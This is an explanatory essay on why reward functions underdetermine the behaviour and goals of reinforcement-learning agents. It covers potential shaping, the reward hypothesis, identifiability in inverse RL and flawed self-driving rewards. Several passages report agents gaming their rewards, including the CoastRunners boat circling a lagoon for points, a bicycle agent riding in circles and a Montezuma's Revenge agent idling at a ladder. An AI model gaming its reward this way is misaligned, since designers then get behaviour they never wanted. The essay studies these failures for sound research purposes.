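# Why reward functions underdetermine behaviour, and what this means for interpreting AI goals

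## Rewards, policies and goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The scores come from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the system takes. Training produces a way of acting, and the rule that shaped it may not appear anywhere inside the trained system. How far anyone can infer behaviour from a reward function, or a reward function from behaviour, therefore needs its own investigation. People nevertheless tend to treat the rule as a statement of the system's goals, because engineers choose it to convey what they want done and the system learns to score well on it.

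### The vocabulary

In the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a small flat, the robot is the *agent*. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, its battery charge and the location of the dust. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as rolling one tile north. The *environment* is everything outside the agent's control, and its *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Rolling north usually moves the robot one tile, but sometimes a chair leg blocks it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The *reward function* here gives +1 for each gram of dust the robot picks up and 0 for everything else.

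The *return* is the sum of rewards over a course of action, with later rewards usually counting for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does better by getting the reward sooner. One can also think of 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at the next step.

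An *optimal policy* earns the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over any randomness in the dynamics and the policy. Which policy is optimal depends on the discount factor γ as well as the reward function. Suppose one gram of dust lies three steps to the west, two grams lie ten steps to the east, and the battery will last twelve steps, enough for only one of the trips. With γ at 0.9, the western trip is worth 0.73 and the eastern one 0.70, so the optimal policy goes west. With the same reward function but γ at 0.99, the trips are worth 0.97 and 1.81, so the optimal policy goes east.

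Training often starts from a policy that is close to random. The agent acts, and a learning algorithm records the states, the actions and the rewards that followed. In each recorded state, the algorithm then makes an action more probable if it led to a better return than usual, and less probable if it didn't. If the policy is a neural network, the algorithm does this by making small changes to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In methods of this kind, the reward affects the agent only through those changes. Once training stops, the policy runs without the reward. This is one basis for the alignment researcher Alex Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target.

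The same scheme fits a language model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the network, which gives a probability for every possible token. Developers first train the network to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to change which answers it tends to produce. Scores may come from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on judgements by people or another AI system about which answers are better. They may also come from a program that runs code the model has written to see whether it works, or compares a mathematical answer with the known one.

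### Why people read rewards as goals

Part of the reason is size. The reward function is one line in plain terms, but a policy written as a table would need a row for every possible state of the flat and the robot. If the flat has 100 tiles and each is either clean or dirty, there are more than 10³⁰ patterns of dirt, before counting the robot's position or battery level. A neural network compresses the table into a manageable number of weights, but a person who looks at the weights learns almost nothing from them.

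In a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ..." (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The vacuum cleaner shows why a reward function is more transferable. In a different flat, a table of moves from the old one sends the robot into walls, but the dust-based reward function still separates good cleaning from bad, and standard learning methods can use it to find a new policy. The Gradient applies the idea to self-driving cars, where an engineer with the right reward function no longer needs to know the details of how the human drivers behaved.

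Ng and Russell's argument concerns "the right reward function", so it is strongest when someone already has that function and wants to describe a task with it. It gives weaker support for trusting a reward inferred from behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts a copied policy, which suits only the dynamics it came from, with a reward, which can "in principle" transfer. But it adds that behaviour in a single environment only partly narrows down the reward, and that earlier work removed the ambiguity by observing an expert under at least two sufficiently different dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more negative result. For a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour depends on reward, a reward learnt under one set of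 dynamics is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies under another, even if the two sets are very similar. The same holds for a small change in the discount factor. Ng and Russell's appeal to brevity is also weaker for language models, since a reward model is itself a large network that nobody can read at a glance.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a broader claim in 2004, now known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If that is true, identifying an agent's goal means finding a reward function.

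Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by imagining a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. She can use only Markov reward functions, whose output depends on the present state and action and not on what came earlier. She cannot convey a task in which Bob must go all the way round a grid but may choose either direction. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way Bob was already going, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account. If it rewards steps in both directions equally, Bob can collect as much by shuffling back and forth between two squares. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* identifies whole classes of task that Markov rewards also cannot express, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that require avoiding risk as well as scoring well on average.

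The hypothesis survives in a conditional form. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward function can express such preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

- Any two prospects compare: one is better, or they are equally good.
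- The ranking never runs in a circle.
- Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not reverse their order.
- If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The last condition is their own addition. It gives the value of a history the form of a return: the reward for the first step plus a discount factor times the value of the remainder, though the discount may vary from step to step. Several known counterexamples violate at least one of the conditions. A goal such as "drive as fast as possible, provided that average risk stays under a limit" can violate the third and fourth. Some risk-averse goals violate the fifth, but including more of the past in the state fixes this. A background assumption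 of the theorem excludes one counterexample from Abel and colleagues, which ranks one policy above another although both produce exactly the same histories.

Some real goals may not meet the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals whose parts cannot be compared with each other, as is arguably the case with justice and mercy. In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue that reducing goals to rewards leaves out too much, both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that set their own tasks.

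When interpreting a trained agent, it matters whose preferences the reward represents. Bowling and colleagues treat two cases separately. The preferences may belong to the agent itself, or to a designer (Alice) who sends rewards to a separate learner (Bob). Ordinary training is the second case. The theorem then shows that Alice can express her goal as a reward, but not what Bob will have learnt to pursue by the end of training.

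### What counts as the agent's goal

Even within the field, "goal" has two uses. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) contrasts the sense of maximising return with the everyday sense of an accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. People who ask about an AI system's goals usually mean the everyday sense.

Sutton later proposed that a system has a goal when seeing it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on Sutton's 2016 essay *The Definition of Intelligence*, describes this proposal, which borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To be useful in this way, a claim about an agent's goal should at least explain what the agent has done and predict what it will do in situations where nobody has watched it. For example, the claim that the robot is trying to collect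 dust explains yesterday's trip to the kitchen and predicts that the robot will find a way round a box left in the hall.

Finding a reward function that explains an agent's past behaviour is easy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a method that works for any fixed policy without randomness or memory: assign +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The policy is then optimal, and every past act counts as maximising reward. But this reward doesn't help an observer predict what the agent will do in a new room, because writing it down requires already knowing the policy.

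"The agent's goal" can mean three things, which need separate labels. The *specified reward* is the reward function that developers write or train and then use to train the agent. The *inferred reward* is a reward function that an observer fits to the agent's behaviour to explain it. The *pursued goal* is the outcome that the trained agent's choices track. There may be no such outcome, since a network can instead learn a set of habits that serve no single end.

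Suppose the makers train the vacuum cleaner in a test flat where dust always gathers on a dark rug beside the front door. The specified reward is still +1 per gram of dust. A visitor who sees only the robot's movements notices that it keeps heading for the front door, and fits a reward of +1 for each step spent there. The network has learned to steer towards dark flooring, because dark flooring and dust always went together in the test flat. The specified reward, the visitor's reward and the network's learned tendency all lead to the same behaviour there. The robot is then moved to a home with dusty white tiles in the kitchen, a pale mat at the front door and a dark carpet in the bedroom. It would earn the most specified reward in the kitchen and the most of the visitor's reward at the front door, but it goes to the bedroom. This happens even though the makers' reward measured dust correctly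 and the visitor's reward matched every movement the visitor saw.

What the designers want is distinct from the reward, the policy and the system's goals. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. The vacuum cleaner's makers want a clean flat and use grams of dust collected as a proxy. A robot that emptied its bin onto the floor and swept the dust up again would get plenty of reward, but a better specified reward could fix that. The robot that looks for dark carpet in the bedroom has a different problem, which could arise even if its makers had written a flawless reward.

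### Two gaps between reward and policy

Many different reward functions can produce the same policy. If the makers give +2 per gram of dust instead of +1, every return doubles but the best course of action stays the same. Less obvious changes also preserve the optimal policies. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. This makes it hard to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

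One reward function can also yield many policies, so knowing the reward is not enough to predict how an agent will act. In the simplest case, two routes to the dust are equally long and the reward favours neither. Some situations never come up in training, so the agent's behaviour in them is never rewarded or penalised, and a robot that has never encountered a staircase may do anything at the top of one. Learning may also stop early, leaving the agent with a policy that is good enough but not optimal. Finally, two networks with different initial weights, or two language models first trained on different text, can reach the same score through different habits, which may lead them to act differently in a situation that neither encountered in training.

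## Self-driving cars: what people can learn by reading a reward function

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

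The reward was simple enough to state in one sentence, but specialists still misjudged what behaviour it would produce. Such mistakes are common. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. These mistakes also complicate an argument in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) that rewards may be easier to understand than policies, because capable agents can pursue simple objectives in complicated ways. The paper gives the example of a passenger who can't predict each turn a friend will take while driving to the airport, but can predict that they will arrive there. The passenger can predict this because they already know the destination. Someone reading a reward function sees only the points for each step and has to work out which course of action collects the most.

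Self-driving cars are a good test of how much people can learn by reading a reward function, because engineers often write the rewards by hand as a sum of several terms, and most people can tell good driving from bad.

### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They included every paper they could find from the top robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues that focus on driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and usually wrote to the authors for missing details. Their eight checks on a reward function require only the function itself and some facts about the task, with no training runs.

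| Problem | Sign of it | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the car drives, not for what it achieves | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely showed that it was safe |
| Wrong ranking | The drive that people think worse earns more | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong attitude to risk | Driving earns more than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 rewards |
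| Loopholes | A trained agent has a bad habit that earns points | No blatant cases, but one racing car hugged the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | No term for something people care about | Example: passengers' comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Example: a collision penalty plus a repair bill |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent did well | All 8 teams that described their process |
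| Incomplete description | No discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and failure on the others as a warning. The ranking and risk checks cover nine of the ten papers because a collision appeared impossible in the tenth. One of the nine was about a racing game, to which real safety standards don't apply.

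Shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards good behaviour. Some kinds, such as potential shaping, leave the optimal policies unchanged, but the driving papers mostly added whatever seemed helpful, such as rewards for passing other vehicles and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane or turning the wheel. These habits usually go with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Such terms are still in use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, lists terms for heading alignment and steering smoothness, as well as a small bonus for every time step without a collision. On its own, that bonus would reward a car for staying parked.

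### How often may the car crash?

A 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross road junctions with this reward:

- −0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds
- −10 for a collision
- +1 for reaching the far side

Each term looks sensible. The car should cross without delay, and the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a crossing. To see what the terms imply together, Knox and colleagues calculated the return for three whole drives, assuming a 20-metre path, a 4-second crossing time, a 20-second limit and no discounting.

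- A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway across comes after 10 steps and returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- A car that stays put for all 100 steps gets −1.

The order is right, since crashing comes below staying put and staying put below success. But every real drive carries some risk, so the next question is how much risk makes driving no better than staying put. Let p be the probability of success. The two options break even when

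−1 = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1)

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. At that rate the car makes about five successful crossings for every crash. Five crossings of 20 metres, plus the half-crossing that ends in the collision, come to 0.11 kilometres. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 150 metres earns more on average than one that never sets off.

LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, has the strictest of the nine rewards. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed and is about 2,300 points at the system's average speed, compared with 0.1 points for each tenth of a second of driving. The reward breaks even at one collision every 1.02 kilometres.

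For comparison, Knox and colleagues used human crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). In 2014–2015, US drivers aged 16–17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, and those aged 50–59 had 315. Knox and colleagues also roughly estimated the rate for drunk teenagers by assuming 37 times the sober risk.

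| Driver or reward | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues' reward, break-even | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive's reward, break-even | 1.02 |
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 (rough estimate) | about 3,000 |
| Driver aged 16–17 | about 112,000 |
| Driver aged 50–59 | about 511,000 |

Knox and colleagues calculate that, even under the strictest reward, deploying a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would score higher than not deploying it. The rates in the table give a ratio closer to 3,000. The comparison is also loose because the human figures omit crashes unreported to the police and average over all kinds of road, whereas the papers simulate junctions and crowds, where there are probably more collisions per kilometre. These differences are unlikely to account for a gap this large. Isele and colleagues' reward would need a collision penalty of about ten million,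 instead of ten, to break even at the sober teenager's crash rate with its other terms unchanged.

The break-even point also depends on facts outside the reward function, such as the time limit, so a reader can't calculate it from the three reward terms alone. Isele and colleagues set the limit at 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view of the junction. A car that stays put then loses 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even point falls from five successful crossings per crash to fewer than two.

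The seven rewards that rank a crash above staying parked usually do so because points accumulate with every time step or metre. Chen and colleagues' 2019 reward for driving round a roundabout gives 5 points per tenth of a second at the best speed, minus 0.1 for the time taken. A collision deducts 10 points, which the car regains in about a fifth of a second of driving. Crashing halfway round scores 601.5 in total and staying parked scores −50, so the collision penalty would have to exceed 660 to reverse their order. The reward published with CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, it deducts 0.00002 for wrecking the car completely, the same amount it gives for travelling a fiftieth of a millimetre.

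Neither reward would make a perfect driver crash on purpose, because a collision ends the drive and loses the remaining points. In both cases, a completed trip earns about twice as much as a crash halfway. The size of the penalty matters when the car can't be sure of avoiding a collision, which is true of any partly trained car and on any busy road. If a car could always cross quickly without risk, penalties of ten and ten million would give the same optimal policy, and an observer couldn't tell from its perfect driving which penalty its makers had used.

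A more recent reward function shows the same pattern. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated cars +1 for reaching their destination and −0.75 for each collision, and lets them continue after a crash. A car that crashes once and then arrives gets 0.25, while one that never moves gets 0. Arriving without a crash scores highest, but setting out scores better than staying put unless the car expects more than one collision on the way.

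One defence of mild crash penalties is that they help cars learn. Early in training, a car crashes often, and if the penalty for each crash is large, it may score best by staying parked and so never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a better policy, or with a low penalty that they raise to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the penalty used early in training is weak evidence of how bad the designers think a crash is.

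The way a reward term is defined can imply a trade-off, just as its weight can. Knox and colleagues consider a term that rewards the fraction of the route covered. Under this term, a taxi that always drops its passenger off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

People can find all these problems by comparing whole drives instead of inspecting individual terms. Other researchers have tried to build such comparisons into the design process. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. In its study of 11 people choosing among reward functions, the measure raised their success by 41%. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from the outcomes people say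 they want, then narrows down the weights by asking them to compare alternatives.

### A test with untrained readers

People without technical training can do well when the task is small. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared reward functions with goals in *Goals vs. Rewards*, where a goal is a list of facts that should be true when the task ends. They recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half predicted behaviour from goals and rewards, and the other half wrote goals and rewards to produce a given behaviour. Everyone worked on three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance.

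The rewards were listed in a table with a score for each pairing of a fact and an action. One entry might give the robot 50 points for ending the task while the fact "the robot is holding the suitcase" is true. Participants first watched a video that showed the scores adding up as the robot acted.

In the prediction task, participants saw a goal or a reward table and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93.33% of the time with goals and 91.11% with rewards, a difference of one answer in 45. Guessing would have given about 33%. The two formats took similar time and effort, with no statistically significant difference in either, but 80% of participants said rewards were harder to predict from.

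More surprisingly, when participants watched a video and did the writing task, they wrote a correct reward about 47% of the time but a correct goal only about 18% of the time. The most common mistake with goals was to list things that were true only along the way. For example, participants included "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end. A reward table can include such steps more easily.

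The scoring also favoured rewards over goals. Rani and colleagues computed the optimal behaviour for each participant's reward table and accepted the table if that behaviour matched the video. Many different tables can pass this test, whereas a goal had to contain the right final facts. Four of the 21 correct tables also made some other behaviour optimal, so they didn't fully determine what the robot would do.

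The advantage disappeared in two follow-ups. In one, new videos highlighted which facts had stopped being true, and five participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In the other, 15 people worked only on the suitcase task and scored facts without pairing them with actions. They got 67% right in both formats. Writing rewards also took longer in the main study, at 149 seconds on average compared with 82 for goals, and participants rated it as significantly more demanding.

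The study shows that ordinary people can work out the consequences of a small reward table, but not that they would have foreseen the problems with the boat or the driving rewards. Rani and colleagues note that their agents couldn't get stuck in loops and faced no random events. CoastRunners went wrong because of a loop, and the break-even calculation matters only when crashes happen by chance. Choosing the best of three videos is also easier than predicting, without a prompt, that a boat might circle in a lagoon.

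### Rewards compared with policies

Rani and colleagues compared rewards with goals, not with policies, so their results don't show whether rewards are easier to read than policies. There appears to be no published study in which some people see an agent's reward function, others see its policy, and both groups predict what the agent will do in new situations.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) comes closest to testing what people can learn by reading a reward function. Participants judged the preferences of agents in a highway simulation and in the game Pacman. Some watched videos that summarised the agent's policy. Others saw a reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected return from an action into a part for each reward term. Participants made better judgements with the decomposition than with the videos,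 and seeing both was no better overall than seeing the decomposition alone. But the decomposition showed what the agent had learned to expect, which people can't see by reading the reward function. It also nearly gave participants the answer, because they were asked about the agent's preferences and not about its next move.

Estimates of this kind can reveal what an agent's behaviour doesn't show. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an agent in a strategy game appeared never to attack friendly units, yet its estimates included a loss of points for damaging them, which it had learned while still exploring. Only eight participants noticed this mismatch, and all eight had seen displays of rewards. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) asked people to predict an agent's actions in new states, but it gave them only a summary of the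 policy and had no group that saw the reward.

### Why rewards mix means with ends

A reader who can calculate every return from a reward function may still not know what its designers want. Min and colleagues' 2019 reward function for motorway driving gives 0.5 points for overtaking and deducts 0.25 for changing lanes. The designers may dislike lane changes for their own sake, think them dangerous, or have found that the car learned better with the penalty.

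Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto explained in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) why it can make sense to reward a means. They separated the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. The *optimal reward problem* is to find, among a set of candidate rewards, the one that leads a particular agent to the highest fitness:

best reward = the r that maximises E[fitness of the agent's history when it learns from r]

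E is the average over the environments the agent might face. The agent's history includes the mistakes it makes while learning, so which reward works best depends on how well it learns. If an agent could work out the best policy at once, fitness itself would be as good a reward as any. An agent with little time or foresight may do better with a different reward. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid with food in one place and water in another. Fitness counted only the time when the agent was not hungry, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The most successful rewards took both hunger and thirst into account. Someone who read such a reward might think the designer cared about water.

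Trial-and-error tuning is an informal version of this search, since engineers change the weights until their particular car drives well. The resulting reward function reflects the weaknesses of the learning algorithm as well as the engineers' aims. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may have unknown effects in other settings, or when training lasts longer than it did during tuning.

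*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage a small reward for a means can do. Its example has three states. The agent is usually in a start state, where the reward is 0. Its attempts to leave rarely succeed, say once in 100 steps. When one does, the agent passes through a middle state, where the reward is −1, to an end state with a large reward, say 100, and then returns to the start. The agent can also choose to stay in the middle state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step over the long run.

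A full trip takes about 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer sees that the middle state leads to the prize and gives it a small positive reward as encouragement.

| Reward in the middle state | Average per step from making trips | Average per step from staying in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (what the designer really wants) | 0.97 | −1 |
| +1 | 0.99 | 1 |
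| +5 | 1.03 | 5 |

At +1, a hundredth of the prize, the best policy is already to enter the middle state and stay there. By the designer's measure, this scores −1 per step, the worst possible result. The example is so sensitive because the agent can't reach the prize often but can stay in the state on the way there indefinitely. Potential shaping avoids this problem because it subtracts the bonus for a promising state when the agent leaves it and gives almost no reward for staying.

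The same confusion can arise when developers learn a reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream but can't tell why from the choice alone. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for health, in which case she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

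A common way to train a reward model is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip, but they may also consider where each clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and each clip shows a single step, then with enough data the learned reward for a state equals its *value* (the reward expected from there onwards) plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent trained on that learned reward stays in the middle forever if the prize is large enough. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

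The proofs about bad outcomes cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than their definition allows. But they point to a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave points for getting close, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

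## A three-state corridor where opposite-looking rewards give one policy

An agent moves along a corridor with three states: A, B and G. From A it can stay where it is or go to B. From B it must go back to A or on to G, where the episode ends. Every move succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Here are two reward functions for the corridor.

| Step | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
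| A to B | 0 | +9 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 |
| B to G | +1 | −9 |

R1 and R2 have the same optimal policy, which is to go to B and then to G. Anyone reading R1 would say that the agent is supposed to reach G, while someone reading R2 would probably say that it is supposed to reach B and keep away from G. As with the driving rewards, comparing whole courses of action shows that the optimal policy is the same.

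| Course of action from A | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B, then to G | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 |
| Stay at A forever | 0 | 0 |
| Move between A and B forever | 0 | 0, since each round trip is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |

From B, going straight to G returns 1 under R1 and −9 under R2. Turning back and then walking to G returns 0.81 under R1 and −9.19 under R2. Going straight to G is therefore better by 0.19 under both rewards. R2's penalty for entering G doesn't deter the agent, because it can't stay at B and turning back gives an even lower return.

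R2 is R1 plus potential shaping, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), with Φ equal to 10 at B and 0 at A and G. The shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward for moving from A to B. It subtracts 10 from the reward for each step out of B, so the reward for entering G changes from +1 to −9.

### Why shaping cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The proof is short. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds this to its return:

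[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes. After n steps, everything has cancelled except

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, while Φ(sₙ) stays bounded because there are finitely many states. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so every course of action from that state loses the same amount. From B the loss is 10, which is why returns of 1 and 0.81 became −9 and −9.19. Because the cancellation holds on every path, it also holds on average when the environment or the policy is random.

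The argument applies to bad policies as well as optimal ones. Klassen (2016) points out in slides on the proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping therefore also preserves near-optimal policies. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

If an episode can end, Φ must be zero in the final state. Suppose the episode ends at G, and Φ is −10 there and 0 elsewhere. Entering G would then give a reward of 1 − 9 = −8. No later step would cancel the loss, so the agent would do better to stay at A.

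Bonuses that don't have this form can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the added rewards must sum to zero round any loop, as they do with a potential.

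Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If someone who knows nothing more about the environment adds anything other than potential shaping to a reward, the best policy for the new reward may be a poor one for the old. So apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that is safe in every environment.

Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. For a broad class of ways of choosing actions, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable. On this view, the potential of 10 at B is a guess about how promising B is, which the designer gives the learner at the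 outset. The +9 for reaching B conveys that guess and is not part of the task.

### Changing the discount factor

Now keep the numbers in R2 as they are, but give them to an agent whose discount factor is 0.5. Starting from A, it can go to G for a return of

9 − 0.5 × 9 = 4.5

or it can move between A and B forever. Each round trip is now worth 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, and each begins two steps after the last, so the total is

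4 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25² × 4 + … = 4 / 0.75 = 5.33

Under R2, the agent should never enter G. Under R1, going to G still returns 0.5 and moving back and forth returns nothing, so the agent should go to G as before.

R2 gives the agent 9 for reaching B and takes away 10 one step later if it turns back. When γ is 0.9, the penalty is discounted to 9, so the agent gains nothing from the round trip. When γ is 0.5, the penalty is discounted to only 5, and the agent does best to keep going to B and turning back. With R2's numbers fixed, this happens for any discount factor between about 0.13 and 0.87. If the designers had recalculated the shaping for γ = 0.5, the step to B would have given 5 instead of 9, and the two rewards would again have led to the same policy.

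A reader who sees only the table for R2 therefore can't tell whether the agent should go to G or avoid it. That depends on the discount factor, which Knox and colleagues found was often missing from papers on self-driving cars.

### Gambles with the same average

Shaping moves reward between consecutive steps, but reward can also move between the possible outcomes of a single action. Suppose an agent can either take 10 points or pull a lever that opens a red door or a blue door with equal probability. The episode ends after either choice.

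| Reward function | Red door | Blue door | Average at even odds | Average if red opens 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | +100 | −100 | 0 | 80 |

At even odds the lever is worth 0 on average under both rewards, and the agent should walk away. An observer could watch it walk away any number of times without learning whether its reward was X or Y. If someone adjusts the mechanism so that red opens 90% of the time, an agent with reward Y should pull the lever, while one with reward X should still walk away.

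Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. It covers any change that keeps the average reward for each action in each state the same, given the probabilities of the outcomes, so the reward for an impossible step can change freely. Every move in the corridor has a certain outcome, so changing the rewards for impossible steps is the only kind of S′-redistribution available there. For example, a penalty of 1,000 for jumping straight from A to G would have no effect unless someone built a shortcut.

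### What a policy reveals about its reward

Skalse and colleagues ask how much an observer could learn about a reward with unlimited data. They sort all possible reward functions into groups, where two rewards share a group exactly when they would produce the same data, and call this sorting an *invariance partition*. If the data are the agent's optimal choices in the corridor at γ = 0.9, R1 and R2 belong to the same group, so the observer can identify the group but can't tell which reward in it the agent has.

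Grouping rewards also shows whether the ambiguity matters for a given use. An engineer who will use the reward to compute a policy can group rewards by the policy they lead to. If rewards that the data can't tell apart always fall in the same group, the engineer can use any reward that matches the data.

How large the groups are depends on how the agent chooses. For an agent that acts optimally, they are very large. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy fixes the reward only up to what they call *optimality-preserving transformations*. To build one, pick any number Ψ(s) for each state s, to serve as the new value of being there. Then choose any new reward R′ that satisfies

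average of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all the others. The inequality puts no limit on how bad the other actions may be. In the corridor, adding a penalty of 100 for staying at A changes nothing about the optimal policy.

The theorem assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. Without that assumption, we can infer even less about the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

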